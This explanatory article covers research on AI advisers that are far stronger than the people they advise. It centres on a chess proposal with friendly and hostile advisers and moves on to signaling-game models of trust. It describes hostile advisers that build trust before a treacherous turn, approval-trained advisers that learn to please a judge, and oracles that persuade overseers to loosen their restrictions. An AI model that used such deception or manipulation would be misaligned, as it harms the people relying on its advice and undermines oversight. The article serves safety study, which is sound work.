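# Training AI advisers that are far stronger than the people they advise

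## Advice the receiver cannot check

An AI adviser recommends what to do and leaves the decision to someone else. The *adviser* is the stronger program or person, and the *advisee* is the weaker one, who receives the recommendation and decides. Chess players have worked in such pairs for decades. Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and professionals now prepare with engines that no human can match. Because the engines are so much stronger than the players and every game has a definite result, chess is a convenient place to study how an advisee can benefit from advice it cannot check. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed studying this by training some chess advisers to help the player and others to sabotage them, without telling the player which kind they have.

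In one composed chess endgame, Black can capture White's queen, the strongest piece on the board, with a rook, but an engine correctly recommends a different rook move. The capture would leave White with no legal move and not in check, which is stalemate, a draw, while two other rook moves win. According to ChessBase's *cooks and finds with 8 piece tablebases* (2022), sparing the queen was so counterintuitive that the idea escaped everyone who had no tablebase (a database holding the exact result of every position with a given small number of pieces). A club player advised by the engine could find the stalemate by looking for it, but could not check the proof that the other moves win, which is stored in tables of some 70 terabytes.

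Much stronger players have the same difficulty. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports a trial in which four grandmasters solved puzzles where the move chosen by AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, counted as correct. On their first attempt they matched it on 0, 25, 33 and 38 percent of the puzzles. In one position AlphaZero's line included pushing the pawn in front of its own king, which chess players are taught can expose the king to checkmate. A grandmaster who had seen the whole line still described the push as "not natural". The researchers had picked ideas that occur in AlphaZero's games but rarely in human ones, so agreement would be higher in ordinary positions, where a grandmaster least needs an adviser.

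Advice is useful only when it differs from what the advisee would have done anyway. Such advice tends to look wrong to the advisee, who would otherwise have thought of it. A chess player who follows only the advice that makes sense to them avoids a good deal of bad advice, but also rejects good advice they don't understand, such as a warning not to capture a queen offered as a trap.

### The skill gap

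Chess has a measure for the distance between adviser and advisee, the *skill gap*. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference *d* between two ratings predicts the stronger player's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

Equal ratings give *d* = 0 and an expected score of one half. For a gap of 700 points, the exponent is −1.75, 10 to that power is about 0.018, and *E* is 1/1.018, or about 98%. Over a hundred games, the weaker player can expect a little under two points, say three draws and 97 losses. The international chess federation, FIDE (2023), instead uses a printed table, which gives 99% for any gap between 620 and 735 points. An older page of its handbook, *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to its tables. The two differ slightly because the table is based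 on a normal curve and the formula on a logistic one, which gives the weaker player a slightly higher expected score when the gap is large.

In the Elo formula, every 400 points of rating difference multiply the stronger player's odds by ten. The formula gives a grandmaster rated 2700 odds of a thousand to one against a club player rated 1500, and the engine is stronger than the grandmaster. Figures for gaps this large are not very reliable. FIDE's table lists an expected score of 1.0 for any gap above 735 points, and weak players score better than Elo's model predicts. Ratings are also meaningful only within a pool of players who play each other, and engines mostly play other engines.

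A more basic reason not to rely on the rating gap is that it measures who wins, while an advisee needs to know whether they can check the advice. A club player may need half an hour to find a mate in two but only ten seconds to confirm it once someone points it out. The pawn push in front of the king remains hard to understand even after an explanation. *Legibility* is how easily a weaker party can follow and check an answer. It can differ enormously between two recommendations from the same engine to the same player, even though the gap is the same.

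### Where strong advisers come from, and why their advice may be bad

AlphaZero's moves look strange partly because its training never rewarded moves for looking sensible to a person. Earlier engines judged positions by criteria that people had written down, such as the rule that a knight is worth three pawns. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess. It improved by *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries actions, receives a number (the reward) that reflects how things turned out, and adjusts itself so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. In chess the reward is the result of the game. AlphaZero trained through *self-play*, playing against copies of itself, so its opponent was always about as strong as it was and practice required only computing time. Miller and colleagues report that when DeepMind matched it in 2017 against Stockfish, then the strongest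 engine, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

The same method can in principle produce advisers, and the kind of adviser it produces depends on what is rewarded. If the adviser is rewarded when the advisee wins, training pushes towards a *friendly adviser*, one whose goal is that the advisee succeeds. A friendly adviser can still give bad advice by mistake. ChessBase describes a position from the 1998 World Under-18 Championship in which Black could force mate in 370 moves, starting with the only winning move on the board. A strong engine found that move after a minute but still rated Black as only slightly better. It would have given a player the right move but a misleading answer about whether the game was worth playing on.

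An adviser can also give bad advice because it has learnt to please. Suppose its reward comes from a *judge*, meaning the weaker person or model that rates, accepts or rejects a stronger system's answers. If the judge is our club player and rates each suggestion on sight, capturing the queen will get higher ratings than the moves that win, and training will strengthen the adviser's habit of recommending it. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training rewards what the judge can see. The problem gets worse as the gap in strength widens, because the judge sees a smaller share of what matters.

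The adviser's goal may instead be for the player to fail. Such a *hostile adviser*, which Miller and colleagues call "anti-aligned", cannot recommend blunders that the player will recognise, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good but turn out badly later. It may also give good advice for a long time first, and it can say anything that a friendly adviser can.

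A single bad move looks much the same whether it comes from an honest engine, an adviser trained on approval or a hostile adviser, but each errs in different places. An honest engine errs in positions that are hard for it, which may have little to do with where the player is weak. An adviser trained on approval errs where its judge cannot see the mistake. A hostile adviser also looks for those places, and can wait until a mistake will do the most damage. A long record of sound recommendations is therefore strong evidence that an honest engine is reliable. It is weaker evidence for an adviser trained on approval if the same judge kept the record. A hostile adviser may have given good advice only to gain the player's trust.

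### Following too much and following too little

The advisee needs *calibrated trust*, which means following advice as often as its quality warrants. Researchers who study people and machines distinguish trust from the behaviour it leads to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) defines trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, and reliance as acting on that party's advice. A player may distrust an engine and still play its move because they have no better idea.

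*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much of this research builds on, describes two errors people make with automation. Misuse is relying on it where its assumptions fail, and disuse is rejecting help it could have given. Later papers mostly use the terms over-reliance, for accepting incorrect advice, and under-reliance, for rejecting correct advice. Lee and See observe that trust guides reliance when complexity makes a full understanding of the machine impractical, as is normally the case for people who use chess engines.

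To measure these, experimenters usually ask people to decide alone, show them the advice, and let them decide again. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out the four results that matter:

| | Person switches to the advice | Person keeps the first decision |
|---|---|---|
| First decision right, advice wrong | Over-reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| First decision wrong, advice right | Correct reliance on the AI | Incorrect self-reliance |

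Filling in that table requires knowing the right answer, which the experimenter does but an advisee in the middle of a game does not. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that some studies skip the sorting and measure only whether the person and machine together do better than the person alone. That is easier to measure, but the pair can do better even when the person accepts a lot of bad advice.

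Following advice at the right rate is also not enough. Suppose that a player and an engine disagree a hundred times, that one of them is right each time, and that the engine is right in 80. A player who follows it in 80 cases picked at random ends up right in 68 of them: 64 from following good advice and 4 from ignoring bad. A player who follows it every time gets 80. If the player cannot tell the cases apart, the engine's quality warrants following it always, and twenty bad moves are the price. Doing better takes some sign of which twenty they are, and so *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) works with a definition of appropriate reliance that turns on telling correct advice from incorrect and acting on the difference. The signs available to an advisee are of four kinds:

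- Outcomes: the advisee may learn afterwards whether the advice was right, which is *outcome feedback*, although in chess the result arrives dozens of moves later and does not reveal which move decided it.
- Stated reasons: the adviser can give the line of play behind its recommendation, which helps only if the advisee can follow it and bothers to, and *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes that people may scrutinise an AI's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion.
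- Other advisers: a second opinion can expose a mistake or lend it weight, and in the question-answering games of *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) teams that had started with the right answer were misled 1.7% of the time overall but more than 10% of the time when two AIs agreed on a wrong one.
- Consistency between answers: the advisee can put one question in several forms, or ask again a few moves later, and look for contradictions.

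### An AI that can only send messages

A chess engine that advises a player can affect the game only through the moves the player makes. Some researchers have suggested restricting far more capable systems in the same way. An *oracle* is an AI that can affect the world only by sending and receiving messages. It is *narrow* if it is strong in one domain, as a chess engine is, and *general* if it is strong in all of them. People might ask a general oracle how to cure cancer.

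*Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined the idea at length, defining an Oracle AI as one that acts in the world only by answering questions, and criticised various methods of controlling it. The name predates that paper, and LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was already discussing the idea on a mailing list in December 2005. The idea attracted Bostrom (2005, *Re: Passive AI*) because the goal seemed easier to write down. Telling a machine to remake the world in accordance with humanity's considered wishes requires a specification of those wishes, whereas it looks more manageable to tell it to find the most accurate answer it can within five seconds, using these circuits and these sources, and print ten pages. People could then ask about the consequences of various actions before taking any of them, and ask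 how to build the next AI more safely.

Bostrom was replying to Michael Wilson, who thought an oracle would be easier to build than the alternatives but still tremendously dangerous. Wilson wrote that anyone who asks an oracle for a plan of action lets it optimise reality "using you as intermediary". *Dreams of Friendliness*, another early essay, similarly objects that a powerful optimiser that does not share our values is frightening even if it only "wants to answer questions". Bostrom did not dispute that the answers would be powerful. He wanted to limit who could ask, and argued that a careless person using an oracle was probably no worse than the same person building an unsafe AI that acts on its own.

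Wilson's point applies to every adviser. A restricted channel limits what the machine can do by itself, but not what people do after reading its messages. A capable enough machine might also persuade its overseers to loosen the restriction, through bribery, blackmail or a convincing show of goodwill. Refusing every recommendation would remove most of the danger, but there would then be no reason to build the machine. Keeping answers short and letting only a few approved people ask questions reduces the risk, but a ten-page recipe for a drug can still contain a flaw that none of its readers would recognise, and that flaw could harm people if the readers make the drug.

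## The 2020 proposal to train friendly and hostile chess advisers

Miller and colleagues asked how a chess player should use advice from a much stronger adviser who may want the player to lose. The player knows the probability that the adviser is hostile, which is high enough that ignoring all the advice would work better than following all of it. The player might do better than under either policy by following only some recommendations. The paper proposes testing this by training the advisers and the player together, using the methods that produced AlphaZero. It reports no experiments, so its figures are illustrative.

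### The four players

The design needs an advisee, a friendly adviser, a hostile adviser and an opponent. All four are machines at first, because training takes millions of games, far more than a person could play. A game goes as follows:

1. A random draw gives the advisee one of the two advisers for the whole game. The advisee knows the odds, for instance that 30% of advisers are friendly, but not which adviser it has.
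2. Before each of the advisee's moves, the adviser sends it a message.
3. The advisee chooses a move and the opponent replies, until the game ends.
4. The advisee and its adviser learn from the result, each according to its own goal.

The simplest message is a single suggested move. The adviser could also suggest several moves, so the advisee can pick one it understands. It could give reasons for its suggestions too, though these also give a hostile adviser more ways to mislead. Miller and colleagues thought it would be useful to learn how message length affects the outcome, and how much an advisee gains if it can ask questions.

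The advisers are stronger than the advisee because they have more computing power, so the skill gap is easy to adjust. The effect of a wider gap is hard to predict because a stronger friendly adviser can offer better moves, but a stronger hostile adviser can hide its traps further ahead in the game, and the advisee can check less of the advice from either one.

### Why the opponent trains alone

The opponent learns only by playing against itself. It plays the advisee too, but learns nothing from those games.

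If the opponent learned from games against advised players, it would discover that the player sometimes has a hostile adviser. It could start setting traps that a competent player would avoid but a hostile adviser might recommend walking into. The advisers and the opponent would then have to anticipate each other. Miller and colleagues wanted to avoid this complication. They also thought that training the opponent separately better matches the first uses of a general oracle, when people would probably ask it about the natural world. A natural system, such as the chemistry of a drug, does not change because someone has consulted an oracle about it.

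Without advice, the advisee should also be as strong as its opponent. A friendly adviser can hardly help an advisee that already wins nearly every game, and a hostile adviser can hardly hurt one that nearly always loses. In an even match, a little advice has a large effect. In *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), a strong engine advised a weaker one on a small number of moves per game. The average score rose from 0.51 without help to as much as 0.71 with one well-timed intervention, and to 0.822 with two. By the Elo formula, a player about 265 points stronger than the opponent would score 0.822. When the strong engine could step in three times, it did so in only 44% of games, because the side it was helping was often already winning. That adviser was always friendly, so the results don't show whether an advisee could recognise good advice.

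Two copies of one trained chess program start out equal, but the copy that becomes the advisee keeps changing as it learns to deal with advisers. It may learn some chess from them, or come to rely on them and get worse. Miller and colleagues therefore propose testing the two copies against each other without advisers and adjusting their computing power until they are equally strong.

### When the advisee stops listening

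The most important thing to measure is the probability of friendliness below which the advisee ignores everything its adviser sends.

An advisee as strong as its opponent scores 0.5 on average by playing alone. Suppose for simplicity that following a friendly adviser on every move always wins and following a hostile one always loses. If 40% of advisers are friendly, an advisee that follows blindly scores 0.4, which is worse than playing alone. An advisee that does better by listening must therefore have some ability to tell good advice from bad. Benefiting when only 25% of advisers are friendly requires more of this ability.

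Miller and colleagues say that if the advisee ignored all advice whenever the chance of the adviser being friendly was below 40%, that would be worse news for dealing with a general oracle than if the cutoff were 20%. With a 20% cutoff, an adviser is still worth hearing when three out of four advisers are hostile.

A measured threshold could be too high or too low. Early in training all the programs play badly, so the advisee may learn to ignore messages. An adviser then gets the same results whatever it sends, so it cannot learn to send better messages. The advisee would then ignore advice at 40% because training had got stuck, even if advice could have helped it. Starting with mostly friendly advisers and gradually lowering their share might prevent this. The threshold will look reassuringly low if the hostile adviser has not learnt to deceive well, because the advisee will keep listening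 at odds where a better deceiver would make listening harmful.

Experimenters also need to know whether the advisee is listening to the advice. A move that matches the advice does not show this, because the advisee might have played it anyway. Miller and colleagues suggest that the advisee pick a move before seeing the message, and afterwards only be allowed to keep that move or switch to one the adviser proposed. Every switch is then a case where the advice changed the move. Experiments on over-reliance work on the same principle. In chess, a strong engine can score both moves, so experimenters could estimate how much each switch gained or lost.

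A player who distrusts an adviser can still learn from a recommendation, but the commit-first rule limits how they can use what they learn. If the adviser urges them to move a knight, they might check what the knight was guarding, notice a threat there, and find a third move that deals with it. The rule forbids that third move. It also gives an advisee that usually trusts its adviser little reason to work hard on its first choice, which would make the advice look more valuable than it is.

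### Advisees with little to lose

An advisee in a lost position may follow an adviser it has good reason to distrust, because a hostile adviser can hardly make things worse. Suppose the advisee has a 5% chance of winning on its own, its adviser has a 20% chance of being friendly, and a friendly adviser would turn the game around half the time. Following the advice then wins at least 10% of the time (0.2 × 0.5), twice as often as playing alone. In an even position with the same 20% chance of a friendly adviser, following blindly would score about 0.2 instead of 0.5. The advisee knows no more about its adviser in the lost position than in the even one.

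Hopeless positions could distort the measurement. When most advisers are hostile, an advisee that listens will often end up losing, and many of its switches to a recommended move may come after the game is beyond saving. An advisee with no ability to judge advice would then appear to listen even when its adviser is very unlikely to be friendly. A switch in an even position is much more informative than one in a hopeless position, so Miller and colleagues propose recording the advisee's own estimate of its winning chances throughout the game and comparing it with whether the advice changed its move.

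The proposal also suggests switching from chess to Go, a board game in which the players compete for territory. The advisee could then try to maximise its final score instead of its chance of winning. A player who is thirty points behind can still end up sixty behind, so bad advice almost always lowers the advisee's final score.

### People as advisees

Once the advisers exist, people can take the advisee's place, and their games can train the advisers further. The advisers would then need to understand how people see chess as well as how to play it.

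Even a friendly adviser that the player fully trusts would benefit from knowing which positions people find hard. Miller and colleagues imagine an adviser that plays perfectly. It knows whether each position is won, drawn or lost with best play, and never turns a won position into a drawn one. They guess that a player who followed it against a world-class human might win no more than 99% of games, though they warn against taking the number seriously. To win more often, the adviser would have to choose well among moves that are equally good in theory. Any grandmaster can hold some drawn positions, but others require the opponent to find a series of difficult moves. Both kinds have the same value under perfect play, so an adviser has to learn which ones are hard for people by playing against them or studying their games. Miller and colleagues expect this knowledge to matter even for engines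 well short of perfect play, such as those as strong as AlphaZero.

A hostile adviser depends more heavily than a friendly one on knowing how its advisee judges moves, because a bad move that looks good to one player may not look good to another. Antichess, a variant that resembles a contest in playing badly, is not a guide to deceiving an advisee, because its rules are different and plainly bad moves do not serve the adviser's purpose. Games against a machine advisee are only a partial guide, since a trap that fools a program may be obvious to a club player, and vice versa.

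Deception is also risky for the adviser. If the opponent fails to punish the bad move, the player may see what was wrong with it in time to recover, and then stop listening to the adviser. Good advice given to build trust can backfire too, because it may leave the player with a position they can win without further help. A hostile adviser therefore builds trust by giving advice that makes the result it wants less likely. Experimenters could record when it switches from good advice to bad. Miller and colleagues compare this switch to what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, when a machine's good behaviour turns out to have been a cover.

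The player may refuse the friendly adviser's best moves. Suppose the adviser's strongest move would raise the player's winning chances by 10 percentage points but looks so odd that the player would accept it only 30% of the time. A plainer move would raise them by 5 points, and the player would accept it 90% of the time. If a refusal leaves the player's chances unchanged, recommending the strong move is worth 3 points on average and recommending the plain one is worth 4.5. The adviser should therefore recommend the plain move, and the player never sees the stronger one. The adviser could explain the odd move, but a hostile adviser can offer an equally confident explanation for a bad one.

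Miller and colleagues raise the possibility that a friendly adviser would suggest only moves the player can understand, but they leave the question open until the experiment is run. If so, extra strength may not help the player much. An adviser could gain another 500 Elo points and still recommend only moves that a club player finds plausible.

Games with people are also scarce, because a person might play a few a day, while a program can play millions in training. The proposal cites a customised version of AlphaZero that other researchers had built to predict human moves, with some success in predicting serious mistakes. A similar program could stand in for people during most of the training. However, it would also have to imitate how people respond to advice, and ordinary records of chess games contain no advice.

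### Other versions of the game

The advisee could hear from friendly and hostile advisers together, without knowing which message came from which, instead of from one adviser of unknown type. With one friendly adviser and three hostile ones, each recommendation has a 25% chance of being friendly, the same as in a single-adviser game at those odds, but the advisee knows that exactly one of the four is friendly. It can compare their suggestions, so a hostile adviser has to make its bad move look better than a good one that has also been suggested. Miller and colleagues also consider letting the advisers argue with each other in front of the advisee, as in proposals for AI debate.

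A different task needs no opponent. The advisee picks inputs to a mathematical function, and its payoff is the output. What an adviser can do then depends on how well the advisee can work out the output for itself:

- If it can do so easily, it can check any suggestion, and a hostile adviser can only waste a little of its time.
- If it can do so for some inputs but not others, a friendly adviser would probably look for the best input among those the advisee can check.
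- If it can only make an uncertain estimate, it has to consider who made the suggestion as well as how good the suggestion looks.

The proposal describes the last case as the most interesting. Suppose the advisee already has an input worth 50, and the adviser suggests one that looks to be worth about 60. If the suggestion were random, the advisee should take it. But a friendly adviser would pick an input much better than it looks, perhaps worth 90, and a hostile one would pick an input much worse than it looks, perhaps worth 10. If the adviser has a 40% chance of being friendly, the suggestion is worth 42 on average (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 10), so the advisee should keep the input worth 50. The advisee's estimate of 60 is of little use because either adviser would choose an input that looks that good.

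Design tasks raise the same problem in a more practical setting. For example, the advisee might try to design the cheapest bridge that survives a given stress in a physics simulation, while a hostile adviser suggests changes that seem to improve the design but add a hidden flaw.

The adviser's goal could also conflict only partly with the advisee's. Miller and colleagues give the example of an adviser whose only goal is for the opponent's queen to be captured at some point in the game. Capturing the queen usually helps, so much of the advice would be good. But in the endgame where taking White's queen produces stalemate, this adviser would recommend taking it, turning a win into a draw. After the queen was captured, it would have no reason to help or harm the player. A machine whose training went slightly wrong would probably resemble this adviser more than one that wants the player to lose.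 This adviser may also be harder to detect, because its advice is bad only when the two goals conflict.

The authors expect the method to carry over easily to Go and to chess with altered rules. They think experimenters would learn more from games less like chess, such as those with chance, hidden information or more than two players.

### Hazards

A hostile adviser's chess traps are harmless away from the board, but its output in other domains could be dangerous. Miller and colleagues compare the risk to that of gain-of-function research, in which virologists study how a virus could become more harmful or spread more easily. A hostile adviser that succeeds at the bridge task produces plans for a bridge that looks sound but will fail. Someone could use the plans to deceive real builders. Someone could also mislabel them, and an engineer might then build from them without knowing that a program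 had designed the bridge to collapse.

The worst case in the paper is a task in which the advisee designs beneficial biological agents in a simulation, and the hostile adviser does best by getting the advisee to design a deadly, self-replicating virus. The adviser would in effect be searching for bioweapons that look beneficial. The paper suggests that in some circumstances experimenters could erase the hostile adviser's strategies before any person sees them, but they would then lose much of what they could learn from the experiment. It seems better to keep hostile advisers away from such tasks.

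Another hazard is that people with bad intentions could use the research to train hostile advisers that do harm. Miller and colleagues reply that if others will build such advisers anyway, the research would help people detect and resist them. They also worry that developers who outwit a chess adviser may conclude they can handle a far more capable AI.

### Later attempts

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment with the full design, which would train friendly and hostile advisers together with a weaker advisee who knows the odds. Several experiments have used parts of it. In the first game of *Deception Chess*, played in 2023, a person faced a chess computer with advice from one honest and two deceptive human advisers. In *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026), groups of equally capable language-model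 agents chose chess moves together, and a single saboteur could turn a good position into a losing one.

Outside chess, *Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on 24 tasks, such as finding a safe download among websites that carry viruses, or the best deal among listings that include a scam. Another model, which had the correct answer, sent advice at every step. The models succeeded about 71% of the time without advice. Helpful advice raised this by about 20 percentage points on average, and malicious advice lowered it by about 41. On those averages, a model would need a helpful adviser about two times out of three to do as well as it does alone.

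That figure is not the threshold that Miller and colleagues wanted to measure. These models had not trained with the advisers and were not given any odds, so they had little chance to learn when to stop following the advice. The comparison was also uneven, because a model that already succeeds 71% of the time can gain at most 29 percentage points from good advice but can lose up to 71 from bad advice. The hostile adviser had no special training either. Robinson and colleagues instructed a general-purpose model to mislead. The advised models could partly judge the advice. When asked to rate a recommendation before acting on it, they reliably rated harmful recommendations lower than helpful ones, but they often followed the harmful ones anyway.

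## Theory: when uncertain advice is worth following

An advisee that cannot judge advice may still gain by following it. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which a prize sits behind one of *N* doors. An adviser that knows where the prize is names a door, and the advisee then opens one door. A friendly adviser names the door with the prize and a hostile one names an empty door, so an advisee that follows the advice wins as often as its adviser is friendly. An advisee that guesses wins one time in *N*, so following is better whenever the chance that the adviser is friendly exceeds 1/*N*. With ten doors and an adviser that is hostile 70% of the time, following the advice raises the chance of winning from 10% to 30%.

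The threshold is the advisee's chance of winning without help. With two doors, an adviser needs better than even odds of being friendly, but with a thousand doors, a 1% chance is enough. Asking an oracle to cure a disease that nobody can treat is closer to the thousand-door game, except that a wrong answer can also do harm.

An advisee whose adviser is probably hostile might also try doing the opposite of what it recommends. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors and the adviser has a 30% chance of being friendly. If a hostile adviser always names the empty door, opening the other door wins 70% of the time. But once a hostile adviser realizes the advisee is doing this, it can name the prize door so that the advisee opens the empty one. If it names the prize door two times in seven, the named door has the prize exactly half the time (0.3 + 0.7 × 2/7 = 0.5), and the advisee does no better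 than chance by following the advice or opposing it.

Hostile advisers can turn advice into noise like this only when the chance of friendliness is below 1/*N*. Above that, the friendly advisers alone make the named door a better bet than a guess, even if the hostile ones always name an empty door. In chess, doing the opposite of the advice has a more basic problem, because rejecting one move usually leaves dozens of others.

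### Paying for trust

The advisee can learn about its adviser if they meet more than once. In a second game from Miller and colleagues, the advisee opens two doors, and the adviser names a door before each choice. One door hides a large prize, another a small prize, and the rest nothing. Suppose there are ten doors, the prizes are worth 100 and 10, and the adviser again has a 30% chance of being friendly.

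Two guesses are worth 22 on average, since the ten doors hold 110 between them. A better rule is to follow the first suggestion, and to follow the second only if the first door held the great prize. With a friendly adviser, the advisee collects both prizes. With a hostile one it finds nothing behind the first door, then guesses among the nine that remain, which is worth 110/9, or about 12.2. On average it gets

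$$0.3 \times 110 + 0.7 \times 12.2 \approx 41.6$$

The rule works because a hostile adviser would lose more than it gained by breaking it. To earn trust, it would have to give the advisee 100. It could then steer the advisee away from the small prize, but a guess at the second door would find that prize only one time in nine, so the adviser would save only about 1 on average.

Game theorists call this a separating equilibrium. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which nobody gains by changing only their own. It is *separating* if the adviser's behaviour reveals whether it is friendly or hostile, and *pooling* if both kinds behave alike, so that the advisee learns nothing about which it has. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) also describes mixed cases, where behaviour reveals something but not everything. The standard example of separation is a worker who gets a degree to show employers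 that they are able. This works if less able workers find studying so much harder that a degree isn't worth the trouble for them. In the door game, a friendly adviser loses nothing by naming the great prize, while a hostile one loses 100.

The advisee has to ask whether a hostile adviser would have given the same advice, because even a hostile adviser can give good advice. Suppose the advisee trusted any adviser whose first door held a prize, small or great. A hostile adviser would then gain its trust by naming the door with the small prize, worth 10, and next send it to an empty door. The advisee would end up with 10 instead of an average of 12.2, and its overall average would fall from 41.6 to 40. It would do better to treat the small prize as a sign of hostility, because a friendly adviser would have started with the great one.

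### A trap behind the second door

Suppose that one of the empty doors hides a trap, which goes off only if the advisee opens that door second. Miller and colleagues require only that the trap do much more harm than the great prize does good, so suppose it subtracts 1,000. A hostile adviser can now point to the great prize first, letting the advisee win 100, and then use the advisee's trust to steer it to the trap. The rule that earned 41.6 now loses 597 on average (0.3 × 110 − 0.7 × 900), while guessing both times loses only 78.

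Miller and colleagues conclude that this game has no separating outcome. The hostile adviser would copy anything the friendly one could do to earn trust for its second suggestion, and then make a harmful second suggestion.

However, they overlook one strategy. The friendly adviser can name the trapped door first, while it is harmless. If the advisee can recognise the trap once the door is open, it knows that the remaining doors are safe and can follow the second suggestion to the great prize. A hostile adviser gains nothing by copying this, because the advisee would then lose nothing. If the hostile adviser names an ordinary empty door instead, the advisee has to pick from the other nine, including the trapped one, and loses about 99 on average. The two kinds of adviser therefore behave differently, and the advisee's average loss falls from 78 to about 39.

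Help worth 100 doesn't prove that an adviser is friendly if the adviser could use the resulting trust to do 1,000 worth of harm. Giving up the ability to do that harm is much better evidence, but advisees can rarely tell whether the adviser has given it up. For example, a chess player who avoids one disaster by following a hostile adviser's recommendation can't be sure there isn't another disaster ten moves later.

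### How much a good record proves

Most good moves in chess are worth far less than the great prize, so a hostile adviser can afford to recommend many of them. Bayes' rule gives the trust that such a record warrants. Suppose that friendly advisers always give good advice, that hostile ones do so with probability *q* each time, independently, and that the advisee can recognise good advice afterwards. Starting from a 30% chance of friendliness, the chance after ten good recommendations in a row is

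$$P(\text{friendly}) = \frac{0.3}{0.3 + 0.7\,q^{10}}$$

If hostile advisers give good advice 80% of the time, only about 11% of them would make ten recommendations without a bad one, so ten good recommendations should raise trust to about 80%. If they give good advice 98% of the time, about 82% of them would do so, and trust should rise only to about 34%. The table shows the results for longer records.

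| How often hostile advisers give good advice | Trust after 10 good recommendations | After 50 | After 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 80% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 98% of the time | 34% | 54% | 76% |
| Always, until a planned betrayal | 30% | 30% | 30% |

If a hostile adviser gives good recommendations 98% of the time, a player needs to see 111 good recommendations in a row before trust rises above 80%. Most chess games don't last that many moves, and one bad recommendation in fifty can still lose a game.

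A perfect record can even count against an adviser. Suppose friendly advisers sometimes make honest mistakes and give good advice only 95% of the time, while hostile ones are careful and give good advice 98% of the time. Friendly advisers would then give ten good recommendations in a row 60% of the time, and hostile ones 82% of the time. Seeing such a record should therefore lower the probability that the adviser is friendly, for example from 30% to about 24%.

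The weak point of these calculations is that the advisee has to assume a value for *q*, while the hostile adviser chooses the actual value and will pick whatever makes the assumption most wrong. An advisee that assumes *q* is 80% when it is actually 98% will wrongly conclude after ten moves that the adviser is friendly. Miller and colleagues call this a false separating equilibrium and consider it the best result a hostile adviser can hope for.

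### An enemy that tells the truth

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studied when a hostile adviser should stop giving good advice. In his models, one party must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. Since an enemy can claim to be a friend, an adviser can demonstrate reliability only through its actions. It becomes credible by consistently giving accurate and valuable information, and in some situations it gains by exploiting that credibility. According to Morris's (2001) summary of the result in *Political Correctness*, if friends always tell the truth, an adviser with opposed interests will sometimes tell the truth to build its reputation and sometimes lie to exploit it.

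An enemy adviser's best time to lie depends on how much each round is worth. Suppose there are four rounds, worth 1, 1, 1 and 10. The advisee gains the value of a round by following good advice and loses the same amount by following bad advice. It follows the adviser until it catches a lie, then stops listening. If the enemy lies at once, the advisee loses only 1. If the enemy tells the truth three times and then lies, the advisee gains 3 and loses 10, a net loss of 7. The enemy does better by waiting if the last round is worth more than 4, and by lying immediately if it is worth less.

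An advisee who has done the same arithmetic will stop listening before the fourth round, and the enemy, expecting that, will lie in the third. The enemy can exploit a careful advisee only by being hard to predict. Bils, Judd and Smith (2024) observe that in models of this kind, the enemy usually builds trust first, then destroys it by exploiting the advisee. They find a similar pattern when the target already knows it has an enemy. In their model, the enemy is a spy who may have secret intelligence. A spy who has it avoids using it for a while to seem ignorant, and the target grows less careful.

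A common precaution is to start with small stakes, so that an adviser who lies early does little damage. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, found that stakes increase over the relationship when the potential conflict of interest is large, although in their model the advisee, rather than the adviser, privately knows how large the conflict is.

Starting with small stakes has a drawback, because a patient enemy can earn trust while giving up little. In the four-round example, the adviser gives three honest answers worth 1 each, and the advisee learns almost nothing from them about how the adviser will behave when 10 is at stake. A test can rule out a patient enemy only if the enemy must give up about as much to pass it as it could gain later. Such a test would expose the advisee early to losses of the size it is trying to avoid.

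### Friendly advisers who lie

In the games so far, friendly advisers give the best advice they can. Morris shows that they may not if the advisee suspects them of a particular bias. In one of his examples, a financial adviser may be honest and want what the investor wants, or may be trying to offload surplus stock and always say "buy".

Suppose the stock is equally likely to do well or badly, the adviser's information is right 90% of the time, and there is a 30% chance that the adviser is honest. If the adviser and investor won't meet again, an honest adviser has no reason to lie. Only an honest adviser would say "don't buy", so that advice lowers the investor's estimate that the stock will do well from 50% to 10%. "Buy" raises it only to about 57%, because most advisers who say it are dishonest and would have said it whatever their information was. The same advice would raise the estimate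 to 90% if the investor fully trusted the adviser.

At every meeting but the last, an honest adviser has a reason to lie. Saying "buy" makes them look like someone trying to offload stock, and in Morris's model it damages their reputation even when the stock does well. If future decisions matter enough compared with the present one, the honest adviser will say "don't buy" about a stock they think is worth buying, so that the investor will listen next time. The investor can work this out, so "don't buy" also stops being informative. In the extreme case, neither message gives the investor any information, even though the honest adviser and the investor want the same thing.

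Morris weighs this cost against two benefits of concern for reputation. It makes the dishonest adviser's advice less biased, and it gives the investor a chance to find out which kind of adviser they have. Any of the three effects can be the largest, depending on the numbers.

A friendly chess adviser could face a similar problem. Sacrificing the queen is the kind of move a hostile adviser would recommend, so a friendly one might avoid suggesting it even when the sacrifice wins and the player is willing to accept strange advice.

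### When interests partly conflict

An adviser's interests may only partly match the advisee's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) analyses an adviser who wants nearly what the advisee wants, in a single meeting where the choice of message does not itself affect either party's payoff.

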